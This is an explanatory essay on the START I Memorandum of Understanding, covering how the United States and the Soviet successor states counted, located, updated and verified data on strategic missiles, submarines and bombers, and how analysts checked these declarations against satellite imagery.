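START I had separate rules for counting warheads on bombers. Each American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, up to 150 bombers, and each one beyond that counted as the number it was equipped to carry. The United States had 189 such bombers in September 1990, with 1,968 attributed warheads. The first 150 account for 1,500, which leaves 468 for the other 39, or 12 each. Such Soviet bombers counted as eight warheads each, up to 180 bombers. A bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could hold.

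Attributed totals could therefore overstate or understate the actual number of warheads. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies pointed out that some Russian heavy ICBMs carried one warhead but counted as ten. It also calculated that Russia's 79 bombers, which counted as 562 weapons in 1997, could carry 800. Both governments knew this and accepted an inaccurate number that each could calculate from what it could see.

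### What the first data showed

The 1990 totals compare with the treaty's final limits as follows. Each side had seven years from entry into force to reach them.

| Category | US | USSR | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| Deployed heavy ICBMs | 0 | 308 | 154 |
| All attributed warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
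| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 0 | 618 | 1,100 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 0 | 3,080 | 1,540 |
| Throw-weight of ICBMs and SLBMs (metric tons) | 2,361.3 | 6,626.3 | 3,600 |

The Soviet Union had more missiles and bombers, but the United States had slightly more attributed warheads, mainly because of its bombers. The Soviet Union had to give up 900 missiles and bombers to reach 1,600, and the United States had to give up 646. The Soviet Union also promised in a separate letter to eliminate at least 22 heavy ICBM launchers a year for seven years, or 154 in total, which was half of its heavy ICBM launchers.

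The breakdown of Soviet ICBMs shows how much a total can hide.

| Missile (American name) | Launcher | Deployed | Warheads each | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-11 | Silo | 326 | 1 | 326 |
| SS-13 | Silo | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| SS-17 | Silo | 47 | 4 | 188 |
| SS-18 | Silo | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| SS-19 | Silo | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| SS-24 | Silo | 56 | 10 | 560 |
| SS-24 | Railcar | 33 | 10 | 330 |
| SS-25 | Truck | 288 | 1 | 288 |
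| Total | | 1,398 | | 6,612 |

The total of 1,398 is the same as the number of ICBM launchers in the SALT II table almost twelve years earlier, probably because the Soviet Union had kept retiring an old launcher for each new one, as the SALT limits had required. The largest change in the force was a shift from silos to mobile launchers, which the totals don't show. The Soviet Union had declared no mobile launchers in 1979 but had 321 by 1990, while the number of silos had fallen to 1,077.

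In Section IV, the Soviet Union declared 37 fixed launchers for test flights, while the treaty allowed 25. The limits on deployed weapons came into effect in stages, but this one applied from the first day, so the Soviet Union had to destroy 12 test launchers before the treaty entered into force. The 37 launchers broke no rule in 1990 because the limit did not yet apply. SALT II recorded no number of test launchers, so nobody could have calculated an excess from its data.

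The data also had minor faults. The Soviet figures included 12 launchers for the SS-N-17 missile, all on one old submarine that the Soviet Union had disposed of before the signing. That count was correct for September 1990 but wrong by July 1991, and the two sides left it in until the first update. Annex I swapped the American names for two versions of a Soviet bomber. The American bomber entries did not yet show different categories of bomber at separate bases, as the treaty would require. None of these faults affected a limit, but they suggest that each side had read the document closely.

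### Coordinates to the nearest minute

Each side gave the latitude and longitude of its bases to the nearest minute (one sixtieth of a degree), under rules set out in the US State Department's *Annex J*. Knowing where a base was made its entry much easier for the other side to check.

A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometers on the ground. A minute of longitude gets shorter toward the poles, in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. At 52 degrees north, roughly the latitude of the Russian missile fields at Tatishchevo and Aleysk, it is about 1.14 kilometers. A position given to the nearest minute therefore identifies a rectangle of 1.85 by 1.14 kilometers, or about 2.1 square kilometers. The object could be up to 1.1 kilometers from the stated point.

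The declared coordinates are precise enough for an analyst to find a silo in a satellite photograph, because a silo with its fence and access road is easy to spot in two square kilometers of open country. They are deliberately far too coarse for aiming a missile at the silo, because the Soviet side had said that more precise coordinates might have military value.

It is hard to judge how much the Soviet side had to lose from giving more precise coordinates. The United States could measure the positions of silos from its own photographs, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had already given the positions of some facilities to the nearest second, which at 52 degrees north is a rectangle of about 31 by 19 meters. But the START data covered the silos on which Soviet deterrence depended, and the Americans gave up little by accepting coordinates in minutes, since they only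 needed to match each entry to a place they could photograph.

Two nearby sites could have the same coordinates after rounding, so the owner had to add seconds if two locations of the same type or appearance were within a minute of each other. Silos in a group were exempt and needed only minutes. But if the other side thought any two locations looked alike and could not tell which entry was which, it could say so in a notification. The owner then had 15 days to explain the difference or supply seconds.

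Each country used its own coordinate system, and the two systems could differ by up to 200 meters. The difference doesn't matter when positions are rounded to the minute. It is larger than a second of arc, but it would shift two neighboring sites by almost the same distance in the same direction, so an analyst could still tell which was farther north.

### Site diagrams

Besides coordinates, which give only a single point, each side had to supply a site diagram, drawn to scale, for facilities open to inspection. The first diagrams were due within 30 days of signature, and the two governments exchanged them on August 30, 1991. The treaty was still years from entering into force, so the memorandum made the rules for diagrams and photographs apply provisionally for 12 months, with an option to extend.

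Every diagram had to have a scale, an arrow pointing to true north, road and rail entrances, and a cross marking the point the coordinates referred to. The drawing had to fill about 80 percent of the height or width of a page, and its title had to be in English and Russian. For most facilities the diagram also had to show a boundary that followed, where possible, fences, roads, rivers or railroad tracks, which an analyst can also find in a photograph.

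The rules for buildings are more complicated. The diagram had to show:

- every structure used for weapons or support equipment declared at the facility;
- every other structure intended for such items and large enough to hold them, unless its entrance was too small to let them through;
- the entrance and outline of any such structure below ground.

The diagrams had to show each building's footprint or roof outline, with the buildings in correct proportion and orientation to one another. Such a diagram closely resembles an overhead photograph, so an analyst could compare the two building by building.

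The word "intended" leaves some room for argument. A vehicle shed at a missile base might be long enough for a missile, but if its owner says it is only for trucks, the rule does not clearly require it to be on the diagram. A satellite can measure the roof and may photograph the doors, but its images can't show what the shed is intended for.

Diagrams of rail garrisons such as Kostroma did not need a boundary, because the trains could not leave the track. Instead, they had to show all rail lines, entrances and parking sites, and every associated structure large enough to contain an item open to inspection, whatever its purpose. The canister in which an SS-24 traveled was about 19 meters long and 2.7 meters across, according to the dimensions the parties later agreed on for dismantling it, so a trackside building would need at least that much space to hold one. The diagrams could leave out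 structures that held warheads, because both governments considered such storage too sensitive. The diagrams were therefore for finding missiles, and a government could follow every rule for them without revealing how many warheads it had in storage.

For a base with silos, the owner supplied a simplified diagram of the whole base, showing the location of each silo and the main roads, and a more detailed diagram of the maintenance facility. Air base diagrams showed runways, taxiways, hangars and parking areas. Diagrams of submarine facilities showed the piers and wharves.

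Truck-mobile missiles were the hardest to represent because they could disperse over a wide area. The treaty required a diagram of each restricted area, where the missiles normally stayed, showing the shelters and the roads between them. For the much larger deployment area around it, the owner supplied only the coordinates of points that formed the boundary when joined by straight lines.

Training facilities and test ranges that covered ten square kilometers or more were also declared with a list of boundary points instead of a single reference point. A square site of ten square kilometers has sides of about 3.2 kilometers. On the smallest page that the rules allowed, 21 by 27.9 centimeters, it would appear at a scale of roughly 1:19,000, and a building just long enough for an SS-24 canister would be one millimeter long. A deployment area was far larger, so no building in it would have been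 visible on a single page.

Diagrams went out of date because owners did not have to send a new one each time they put up a building. Changes to a facility's boundary had a separate procedure. The parties also disputed what belonged on a diagram. According to the US State Department's *Supplemental Documents*, the Americans asked about rail spurs missing from the diagram of the garrison at Bershet'.

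### Photographs and measurements

The two governments also exchanged photographs of each type of missile, canister, mobile launcher and bomber covered by the memorandum, most of them on the day of the signing. Annex J required the photographs to be black and white, in focus, well lit, and at least 18 by 24 centimeters. The object had to contrast with its background and fill at least 80 percent of the picture in one direction.

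Every photograph had to include a measuring gauge, placed against or near the object, with alternating black and white sections half a meter long. For everything except bombers, the camera had to be level with the object and at a right angle to its long axis, so that perspective would not distort the proportions. On the smallest permitted print, a 19-meter canister would be about 17 centimeters long and each section of the gauge a little over 4 millimeters. Anyone with a ruler could work out the canister's length, compare it with the figure in Annex F, and look for an object of that length in a satellite picture.

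The photographs also had to show truck-mobile launchers without tarpaulins, once with a missile and once without. The bomber photographs had to show the aircraft from the front right, with as many external nuclear weapons as it was equipped to carry.

Two people can measure the same missile and get different lengths, so Annex J defines the dimensions. A missile's length runs from the edge of the main engine nozzle to where the front section begins, which leaves out the part that holds the warheads. The missile's diameter excludes anything that sticks out. Dimensions under two meters were rounded to the nearest centimeter, and larger ones to the nearest ten centimeters.

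START I defined the length of a missile's first stage in two ways. To identify a missile, inspectors measured the stage between points they could see from outside, such as the nozzle and the place where the stage separated in flight. To decide whether a missile with a longer or shorter first stage was a new type, the treaty used the length between points inside the stage, at the ends of the solid-fuel motor or the propellant tanks. An engineer can alter the outer casing fairly easily, but changing the length of a motor means redesigning the stage. New types came under the stricter rule for attributing warheads.

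### What stayed secret

The public could read how many missiles each base had, but not exactly where they were. At Soviet insistence, the two governments put the coordinates in a separate classified agreement. The American government gave the Senate copies of the site diagrams but did not publish them.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took over its obligations under the treaty. In May 1994 these four countries and the United States wrote the secrecy rules into Annex J. Each party could publish its own coordinates, site diagrams, and diagrams of the coastlines and waters around its submarine bases, but needed permission to publish another party's.

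The agreement, which Equipo Nizkor reproduces, also covered notifications, the messages in which the parties reported movements and changes. No party could publish the original text of another party's notification. The parties kept some of the information in notifications secret. They allowed the release of other information three months after the activity ended, but the party that sent the notification could insist on a longer delay for some of it. Officials who needed the data for their work on the treaty could see all of it.

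These rules kept outsiders from repeating the governments' checks, which were unaffected because each government had the other's coordinates and diagrams. A newspaper or a university could confirm that the published entries added up to the national totals, but it had to find the bases itself, at a time when governments held most of the sharp satellite photographs. The public had to trust the two intelligence services to report what they found. The Soviet side felt so strongly about coordinates that it might not have provided the data at all without these rules.

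### Why there were no shipyards

The most conspicuous omission from the memorandum is naval shipyards, where the Soviet Union built and refitted the submarines that carried 940 of its 2,500 deployed missiles and bombers. The US State Department's *Definitions Annex* lists nineteen kinds of facility under the treaty, from ICBM bases to static display sites, but not shipyards.

The omission was deliberate. If the memorandum had listed submarines at the yards where they were being overhauled, the yards would have become subject to the treaty, and neither navy could have adequately protected its sensitive equipment from visiting inspectors. The two sides therefore listed each submarine at its permanent base, even if it was in a yard hundreds of miles away. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* defends this by saying that satellites and other national technical means could generally monitor submarines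 anyway.

The argument is fairly strong for new submarines. A yard can build one under a roof, which had worried the American delegation in 1972, but must eventually put it in the water. Under Article III, all of a submarine's launchers began to count at that moment, whether or not they held missiles. The argument is weaker for refits, because satellite images can show that a submarine has entered a covered dock but not what workers are doing to its missile tubes.

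The United States benefited from a similar arrangement for some of its submarines, which operated from Holy Loch in Scotland. The memorandum listed them under a missile facility in Charleston, South Carolina, because the American government did not consider Holy Loch a base under the treaty. On the day of the signing, Secretary of State James Baker wrote to the Soviet foreign minister that the United States would end its operations at Holy Loch within five months of the treaty's entry into force.

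Each entry therefore gave the number of submarines assigned to a base, including any away from its piers. An analyst who counted fewer than the memorandum listed learned little, because the others could be at sea or in a shipyard. If he counted more, the owner needed to explain the difference, though the explanation might be that a submarine from another base was visiting.

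## How the START I data were kept current

START I entered into force on December 5, 1994. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and much of the data from September 1990 was out of date. The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*, which is part of the treaty, gave each party 30 days from entry into force to send a complete new set of figures, current as of that day.

### Full updates and single changes

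Each party then had to send all its data again every six months. The first six-month period ran from January 1 to June 30, 1995, and the update was due within 30 days of its end. For six of the annexes, including the technical data and the list of eliminated facilities, a party could simply state that nothing had changed, but it had to repeat the figures for missiles, submarines and bombers every time. Twenty-nine of these periods ended before the treaty expired in December 2009.

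Between updates, each party had five days to report any change in its data. The notification gave the number and type of weapons, their location, and the date of the change. A single event could alter many entries. Destroying a silo, for example, changed the figures for the base, the type of missile, the attributed warheads and the throw-weight. According to the American government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, one notification was enough if it let the other side correct every affected entry.

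Officials could check the updates and notifications against each other. An American official who had entered every Russian notification since January should have arrived at the figures in the July update. If the figures differed, a notification was missing or one of the figures was wrong.

Each party also had to announce by February 1 how many weapons of each type it planned to have at the end of the year. It could change this plan, but it had to give 30 days' notice before exceeding the announced number for any type.

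The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments had agreed in September 1987 to set up. The American center opened on March 22, 1988, and sent its first treaty notification on April 6 (US State Department, *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*). The centers had to acknowledge each START notification within an hour. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that they were still testing the line every two hours.

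A notification started at the base where the change occurred. Checklists in the US Air Force's *Administrative Tools* show American units sending drafts to their major command by computer or fax, and a central office approving them. Both sides numbered their messages, so a gap in the numbers would have revealed a lost one. They also had standard forms for many kinds of event, including Format 144 for moving a museum piece.

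### The recorded life of a silo missile

Suppose a factory builds a missile to replace an old one of the same type in a silo. Years later, the owner removes the new missile and destroys the silo. The notification rules and the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* would produce the following record.

| Event | What the owner reports | What a satellite might photograph |
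|---|---|---|
| The new missile travels from the factory to the base | Type, both facilities, both dates and means of transport, within 48 hours of arrival | A train or truck, but not what is in its containers |
| A crew takes out the old missile and installs the new one | Apparently nothing, since the base's totals stay the same | An open silo door and vehicles beside it |
| The old missile leaves for a storage site | The same details as for the first journey | A train or truck |
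| The owner plans to destroy the silo | Location, method and starting date, at least 30 days ahead | Nothing yet |
| A crew removes the last missile and opens or removes the silo door | The date work began, within five days | Vehicles, then an open shaft |
| A crew destroys the top of the silo | The change in the data, within five days | A crater or a pit |
| The work ends | The date of completion, within five days | The hole, for at least another 90 days |

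The last steps were by far the easiest to check. The crew had to destroy the silo to a depth of at least six meters with explosives, or eight meters by digging, and the silo counted as holding a missile until they had done so. They had to finish within 180 days of opening the door, and could not fill the hole with earth for 90 days afterwards. American analysts knew a month in advance where to look and had at least three months to photograph the result, so a few weeks of cloud were unlikely to stop them.

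The fate of the missile is harder to follow. Its owner could store it, fire it in a test or destroy it. For silo missiles, the treaty prescribed no method of destruction and required no inspection, only a notification of the number, type, place and method. The parties later added a check for some submarine missiles. According to the US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) and the statements published with it, they agreed in 1996 that Russia would leave its drained liquid-fuel missiles in the open, visible to satellites, for at least 60 days.

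The record did not identify individual silo missiles. If a base had 50 in silos and ten in storage, the other side could not tell which was which. Each missile for a mobile launcher, however, carried a serial number, which the treaty called a unique identifier. The owner had to give this number whenever it reported moving or destroying the missile.

A country had to report a new silo's coordinates and missile type within five days of starting to dig. Under Article III of the US State Department's *START Treaty*, the silo counted as holding a missile once the digging and concrete work were finished, or after 12 months if that came first. The 12-month limit prevented a country from keeping a silo out of the count by leaving it unfinished.

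### Visiting weapons

START I counted bombers, like submarines, at their permanent bases. The American commentary on the treaty's definitions, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that "based" refers to long-term operations, not temporary stationing. Otherwise the figures for an airfield would have changed whenever a plane took off, and a bomber could have been counted twice or not at all.

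If a visit lasted more than 24 hours, the owner had another eight hours to report it. Suppose a base had 20 declared bombers and a photograph showed 23. For up to 32 hours after the extra three landed, the owner did not have to report them. If it had sent no notification by then, there would have been good reason to ask about them. The base's entry remained 20 during the visit, and the entry for the visitors' home base still included the three bombers that were away.

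A similar rule applied to rail-mobile missiles. The owner announced at least 24 hours ahead that a train would leave Kostroma for a routine journey, and reported its return within 24 hours. The entry of 12 missiles did not change while the train was away. The other side could also use these notifications to check that no more than half of all rail-mobile launchers were traveling at once. A one-way move to another base did change the data, and the owner had to report both the departure and the arrival.

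### New, closed and altered facilities

A party had to give the name, purpose and coordinates of a new facility at least 30 days before weapons appeared there. For a new missile factory, the deadline was 90 days before the first missile left, which gave the other side time to prepare for permanent monitoring at the gates if the treaty allowed it.

To close a base, the owner had to remove all strategic weapons and their support equipment, and destroy the silos and the shelters for mobile launchers. The base was then listed in Annex E, which covered eliminated facilities. Weapons could still pass through and bombers could visit, but the owner could not resume any other work with strategic weapons there unless it declared the site again as a new facility. A closed rail garrison could not hold railcars that looked the same size as missile cars from above. Analysts therefore had reason to keep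 photographing a base after its figures fell to zero.

Changing the boundary of an existing facility was more delicate, because a government could have put a building out of the inspectors' reach by drawing a line around it. The US State Department's *Annex J to the MOU* therefore made the rules stricter the more an owner wanted to exclude:

- If the new boundary took in all the land inspectors could already visit, the owner only had to report the change.
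- If it left out land but no building that had ever appeared on the diagram as a possible place for weapons, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission had to agree on the boundary and on an inspection of the excluded land.
- If it left out such a building, the owner also had to remove any weapons and say whether it would destroy the building, alter it, or leave it standing for another use.

The owner had to report the change within five days after it took effect and send a new diagram within 48 hours after that. For new buildings inside the boundary, the owner only had to give inspectors an updated diagram when they arrived.

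### Opening stock, closing stock

All these reports fit a simple identity:

closing stock = opening stock + production + arrivals − departures − flight tests − eliminations

This formula follows from the kinds of change the parties had to report, though the treaty does not contain it. Accidental losses must also be subtracted. The following invented example covers one type of missile over six months, with a storage depot, a base with 50 silos, and a test range.

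| | Opening | Production | Arrivals | Departures | Flight tests | Eliminations | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 30 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| Base | 60 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Test range | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 89 |

Arrivals and departures cancel out in the national total, because a missile that leaves one facility arrives at another. If they don't cancel out at the end of a period, a missile is still in transit or a report is wrong.

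Suppose the depot really had 33 missiles at the start and the owner declared only 30. At the end it has 30, but the owner has to declare 27. The arithmetic still balances because the opening and closing figures omit the same three missiles, so the identity alone is not enough to detect a false baseline.

But the owner has to keep leaving those three missiles out. A government that made a false declaration in 1994 and stuck to it would have had to repeat it in all 29 regular updates. The undeclared missiles are also awkward to use. If the owner fires one in a test, the other side will see the flight and expect the declared stock to fall from 89 to 88. But there are still 89 missiles at the declared sites, so the owner must hide another one before an inspector counts them. It could also report a fictitious missile leaving the factory to explain the extra one, but then it would have to falsify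 the production figures too.

A government could also start with honest figures, then report five eliminations after carrying out only two. The result would be the same, with three missiles missing from every later report. Or it could falsely report accidental losses, since it judged for itself whether an accident had happened. But it had to give the date and approximate place, and claiming to have lost several missiles would have attracted attention.

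An honest mistake in one entry could also make the totals wrong. The 1990 figures wrongly included a Minuteman II training silo at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1* and the agreement published after it show that the parties had to change three numbers when they corrected this in October 1992. The figure for Malmstrom went from one to zero, the total for Minuteman II training launchers from four to three, and the national total from 11 to 10.

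In another, longer-lasting error, the United States left a dummy Poseidon missile off its list of missiles on display, although it had stood in a naval museum in Washington since 1980. Russian inspectors noticed the missile, and the United States promised in December 1995 to add it in the next update.

Outsiders could do little of this checking because reports of changes in the data were also kept secret. The State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists these reports as non-releasable. Outsiders could see the opening and closing stocks, but not every movement in between.

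### Four successor states

The Soviet Union had declared its weapons in a single set of national data. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan became parties to START I under a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992, and they had to divide those data among them. The memorandum listed weapons by base, so they could assign each entry to the country where the base was, which the ten totals in the SALT II table would not have allowed.

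According to the 1990 figures, Kazakhstan had 104 of the 308 heavy SS-18 missiles. Ukraine had 130 of the 300 SS-19s and 46 of the 56 silo-based SS-24s. The missiles in Ukraine were all at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the two areas for which SALT II had needed a special counting rule. Belarus had truck-mobile SS-25s. Russia had the rest of the ICBMs and all the missile submarines.

The four countries still shared the Soviet Union's limits, so moving a missile launcher from Belarus to Russia changed both countries' totals but not the joint total. Destroying a silo in Ukraine lowered both Ukraine's total and the joint total.

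The Commission also had to adapt to five parties. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine could set up their own communications centers, equivalent to those in Washington and Moscow. A state that missed a meeting had 30 days after receiving the text of an agreement to object to it. If it did not reply, it was normally bound, so an absent delegation could not hold up a correction to the data.

The updates made it possible to follow the reductions. Around 1996, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* reported 1,607 missiles and bombers for the United States and 1,760 for the four successor states together. Since 1990, the United States had thus made 639 of its 646 required cuts and the successor states 740 of their 900, with about five years left.

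### New START and the end of the updates

START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, entered into force on February 5, 2011. New START limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads each. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) describes a similar system, in which the two countries exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, notified each other of changes, and used inspections to confirm the data.

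The parties had 45 days to exchange complete new databases, as Defence IQ's *Arms control and international security new start* explains, and then updated them through notifications. They could not continue from the last START I update because, after 14 months without a treaty, neither side had a complete record of the other's movements.

This exchange broke down in 2023. On January 31, the United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty, saying it had refused to admit inspectors and obstructed talks about the problem. On February 21, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017, revised 2024) gives these dates. In June, the United States stopped telling Russia the status and locations of its missiles and launchers, calling this a countermeasure, according to Al Jazeera's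 *US cuts data sharing with Russia under New START nuclear deal*. The United States continued to announce missile launches, which a separate 1988 agreement also requires.

The two sides extended New START by five years in 2021, and it expired on February 5, 2026. This ended the limits and the legal duty to exchange data, but the exchange itself had stopped almost three years earlier. The old baseline is missing several years of changes, so a new agreement would need a new one, as New START did in 2011.

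The invented example shows how quickly such a record loses its value without updates. Suppose the owner stops reporting when it has 89 missiles. The other side can still see two flight tests every six months, but it knows only that in the same period the factory makes zero to six missiles and the owner destroys zero to five. After six months, the stock could be anywhere from 82 to 93. After two years, it could be anywhere from 61 to 105. The number of silos is still 50, and a satellite can confirm that at any time.

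Outside analysts can still count Russian and American silos from commercial satellite images, and they can follow submarines through construction yards and ports. To count bombers, they need images of several airfields taken at about the same time, because the planes move between them. Their estimates for truck-mobile missiles are less certain, because a shelter may be empty. START I had reduced this uncertainty by limiting the number of shelters in each restricted area to the number of launchers declared there.

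For stored missiles and for warheads, analysts have to start from the last declared figures and make assumptions about what has happened since.

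## Checking declared launchers and bases against imagery

American intelligence agencies were counting Soviet launchers long before either government declared any. In their *National Intelligence Estimate* of October 1963, which the State Department later published, they reported identifying 18 ICBM complexes with about 220 launchers in various stages of construction. They judged 105 to 120 of these launchers to be operational.

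Analysts can set such a list of places beside a declaration and compare the two. The agencies did not publish their working procedure for SALT or START, but the treaty rules, hearings and declassified estimates suggest steps like these:

1. Before the exchange of data, analysts list every site they know of, with the number and type of launchers, the date of the last clear picture and a margin of error. They then stop changing the list.
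2. They match each declared base to a place on the ground, using the coordinates and site diagrams if the treaty provides them.
3. They count the launchers they can see there and compare the count with the entry, allowing for changes between the date of the data and the date of the picture.
4. They search for launchers at places the other side did not declare.
5. They look for innocent explanations for each difference and report the rest to the officials who decide whether to raise them.

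Analysts could do all five steps under START I, but they could not have done the second under SALT II, because the Soviet Union declared only national totals.

Analysts can measure how good they are at finding launchers if they list the ones they see in imagery before reading the declaration. Suppose they list 190 silos, the other side declares 200, and all 190 are among the 200. The analysts have found 95 percent of the declared silos without help. If undeclared silos were just as easy to find, each would have had a 95 percent chance of being on the list, so the absence of any would be good evidence that there were none. If the analysts had read the declaration first, they might have found all 200, but only because they knew where to look.

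The 95 percent figure is probably too optimistic for undeclared silos, since a government that leaves a silo out of its declaration has reason to hide it. If concealment reduced the chance of finding each silo to 50 percent, five silos hidden separately would all escape notice only about 3 percent of the time.

### Four possible results

| Result | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
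| Declared and seen | The launcher was there on the day of the photograph | What is inside it, and whether there are others elsewhere |
| Declared and unseen | Usually nothing; for a silo, clear pictures of bare ground show that the entry is wrong | Whether a submarine or bomber is away, under cover, scrapped or invented |
| Seen and undeclared | The declaration is wrong, if the owner had to declare the object | Whether the object is a launcher, and whether a notification is on its way |
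| Neither declared nor seen | Nothing | Whether there is nothing to find or the search missed it |

A government may have reason to declare launchers it doesn't have. In the 1972 submarine talks, for example, the Soviet side stood to gain from a high starting figure. An inflated figure would have been harder to maintain for silos under START I, because the owner could remove an invented silo from the data only by leaving a hole in the ground for satellites to photograph.

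Undeclared objects cause the most trouble when analysts cannot identify them. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists "special-purpose silos" first among alleged Soviet breaches of the 1972 freeze on new ICBM launchers. From above, they looked so much like missile silos that the United States asked about them. Sidney Graybeal, who led the American side of the Standing Consultative Commission from 1973 to 1976, listed the same issue as "launch control facilities" in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). His label suggests the United States came to accept that crews would use these silos to control launches, not to hold missiles.

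The Soviet Union raised a similar question about the disused American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which SALT II later left out of the count.

### Silos

Imagery shows where a silo is, roughly how large it is, and whether anyone is digging, rebuilding or demolishing it. Because a silo stays in place, analysts can combine pictures taken months apart into one count, and they need to photograph each missile field only often enough to catch new construction. START I counted even an unfinished silo 12 months after work on it began, which suggests the time scale.

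Cloud is the main obstacle to regular checks. If it hides a field on four out of five attempts, monthly attempts have about a 7 percent chance of producing no clear picture in a year. Two attempts a month reduce that chance to about 0.5 percent. Both figures rest on the assumption that cloud on one attempt doesn't make cloud on the next more likely, which is optimistic for a Siberian winter.

Analysts can count every silo correctly and still misjudge the missile force. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) notes that the Soviet Union put the much larger SS-19 missile into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. The United States had thought that SALT I prevented the replacement of light missiles with heavy ones.

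It can be unclear when a partly dismantled silo stops being a silo. Graybeal ranked Soviet dismantling of silos among the four most important of the eight compliance issues the United States had raised. But he also thought the intelligence agencies were wasting effort on details of launch sites that were almost completely dismantled. START I reduced this problem by specifying how deep the demolition had to go.

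The United States also made checking harder by putting shelters over some of its Minuteman silos. The Soviets complained about the shelters, and Graybeal considered this their only legitimate complaint.

### Submarines

Some submarines are always at sea, so one set of photographs cannot show the whole fleet. Analysts have to keep a running tally from the shipyards, adding each boat when it is launched and removing it when it is dismantled. They need to photograph each yard often enough to see every new hull between its launch and its departure. They check the tally against pictures of the home ports.

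Counts of Soviet missile submarines depend on which stages of construction they include. For October 1, 1972, the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) gives 27 operational submarines of the Y class, the main modern type, and 4 more that were fitting out or on sea trials. Less than five months earlier, Kissinger had told the Soviets that they had 41 to 43 modern boats. The other ten or so were probably still under construction, so the two figures needn't conflict.

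Analysts also had to multiply the number of submarines by the number of missile tubes on each. The Y class had 16 tubes, but the Soviet Union had just launched a version with only 12, which the Americans called the D class. The D class was longer, which helped analysts tell the two apart. Mistaking ten D-class boats for Y-class boats would have added 40 nonexistent launchers to the count.

Covers can hide a submarine's missile tubes completely. Senator Gordon Humphrey (1980), in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, cited press reports that the Soviet Union had draped a canvas tarpaulin over part of a huge new submarine, possibly to hide its missile launchers. Humphrey, a determined opponent of SALT II, considered this arguably a breach of the treaty's ban on concealment. Even if the reports were right, the tarpaulin would have delayed the count of tubes without hiding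 the submarine itself.

### Bombers

Bombers are large and usually stand in the open, so an analyst can count those on an airfield from a single picture. But bombers move between bases, so counting the whole country's bombers requires pictures of all the airfields taken at nearly the same time. If satellites photograph the bases on different days, the same aircraft may be counted twice or missed. Several sets of pictures can show which aircraft are only visiting, and the START I notifications of longer visits also helped.

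An aircraft's purpose is harder to determine. In 1972 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 195 heavy bombers and tankers, made up of 110 Tupolev Bears and 85 Myasishchev Bisons. Fifty of the Bisons were tankers, and without them the total was 145. The Soviet Union's figure for 1978 was 156, between the two totals.

In 1977, Senator Clifford Case asked Secretary of State Cyrus Vance whether the administration's upcoming verification analysis would cover telling a tanker from a transport plane. Vance said yes, but the government deleted the next passage from the transcript that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published.

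Weapons fittings are still harder to see, because many are under the wing. In 1996, the United States and its START partners discussed a version of the Bear that had a third attachment joint under each wing, at the inner position for weapon pylons. According to the US State Department, the parties recorded that the joint was not for long-range nuclear cruise missiles and would not be used for them. A satellite could confirm the number of aircraft but not this statement.

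### What "high confidence" meant

The verification report that the executive branch sent to the Senate in February 1978 divided monitoring into three tasks: counting launchers and bombers, measuring quantities such as a missile's throw-weight, and watching for banned activities. Each task has a different kind of uncertainty. Counts can be off by some number of launchers and measurements by some number of kilograms or meters, while confidence in a ban depends on how likely analysts are to notice a violation.

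The published report gives only one number for confidence. It calls a slightly less than 50 percent chance of detection "low confidence" for the United States, but adds that a Soviet planner would probably see the same chance as a high risk. It also argues that breaking several provisions would make detection much more likely. For example, if each of three breaches had an independent 40 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one would be 78 percent.

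In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave its own assessment:

| Provisions | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Most counting provisions | High or high-moderate |
| Most limits on the qualities of weapons | High to moderate |
| Some other provisions | Low |

According to a footnote, these levels refer to uncertainty, measured in quantities or probabilities of detection, and not to military importance. An error of 1 percent in a count of 1,398 ICBM launchers would be about 14 launchers. That is a small error for an analyst, but if those launchers held ten-warhead missiles, it would amount to 140 warheads. The committee did not publish the numerical ranges behind its terms, so its findings don't show whether a count that could be off by 14 launchers would have qualified as high confidence.

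The committee based its ratings on the assumption that the Soviet Union would keep to its existing practices. It warned that new practices, including some that the treaty allowed, might reduce confidence in the counts, and that a combination of them could greatly complicate the monitoring of weapon qualities. The committee did not name the provisions it had low confidence in monitoring. Vance had told senators in 1977 that the problem areas were in the treaty's protocol, which was to place temporary limits on mobile ICBM launchers and cruise missiles. At least some of the low ratings probably concerned those limits.

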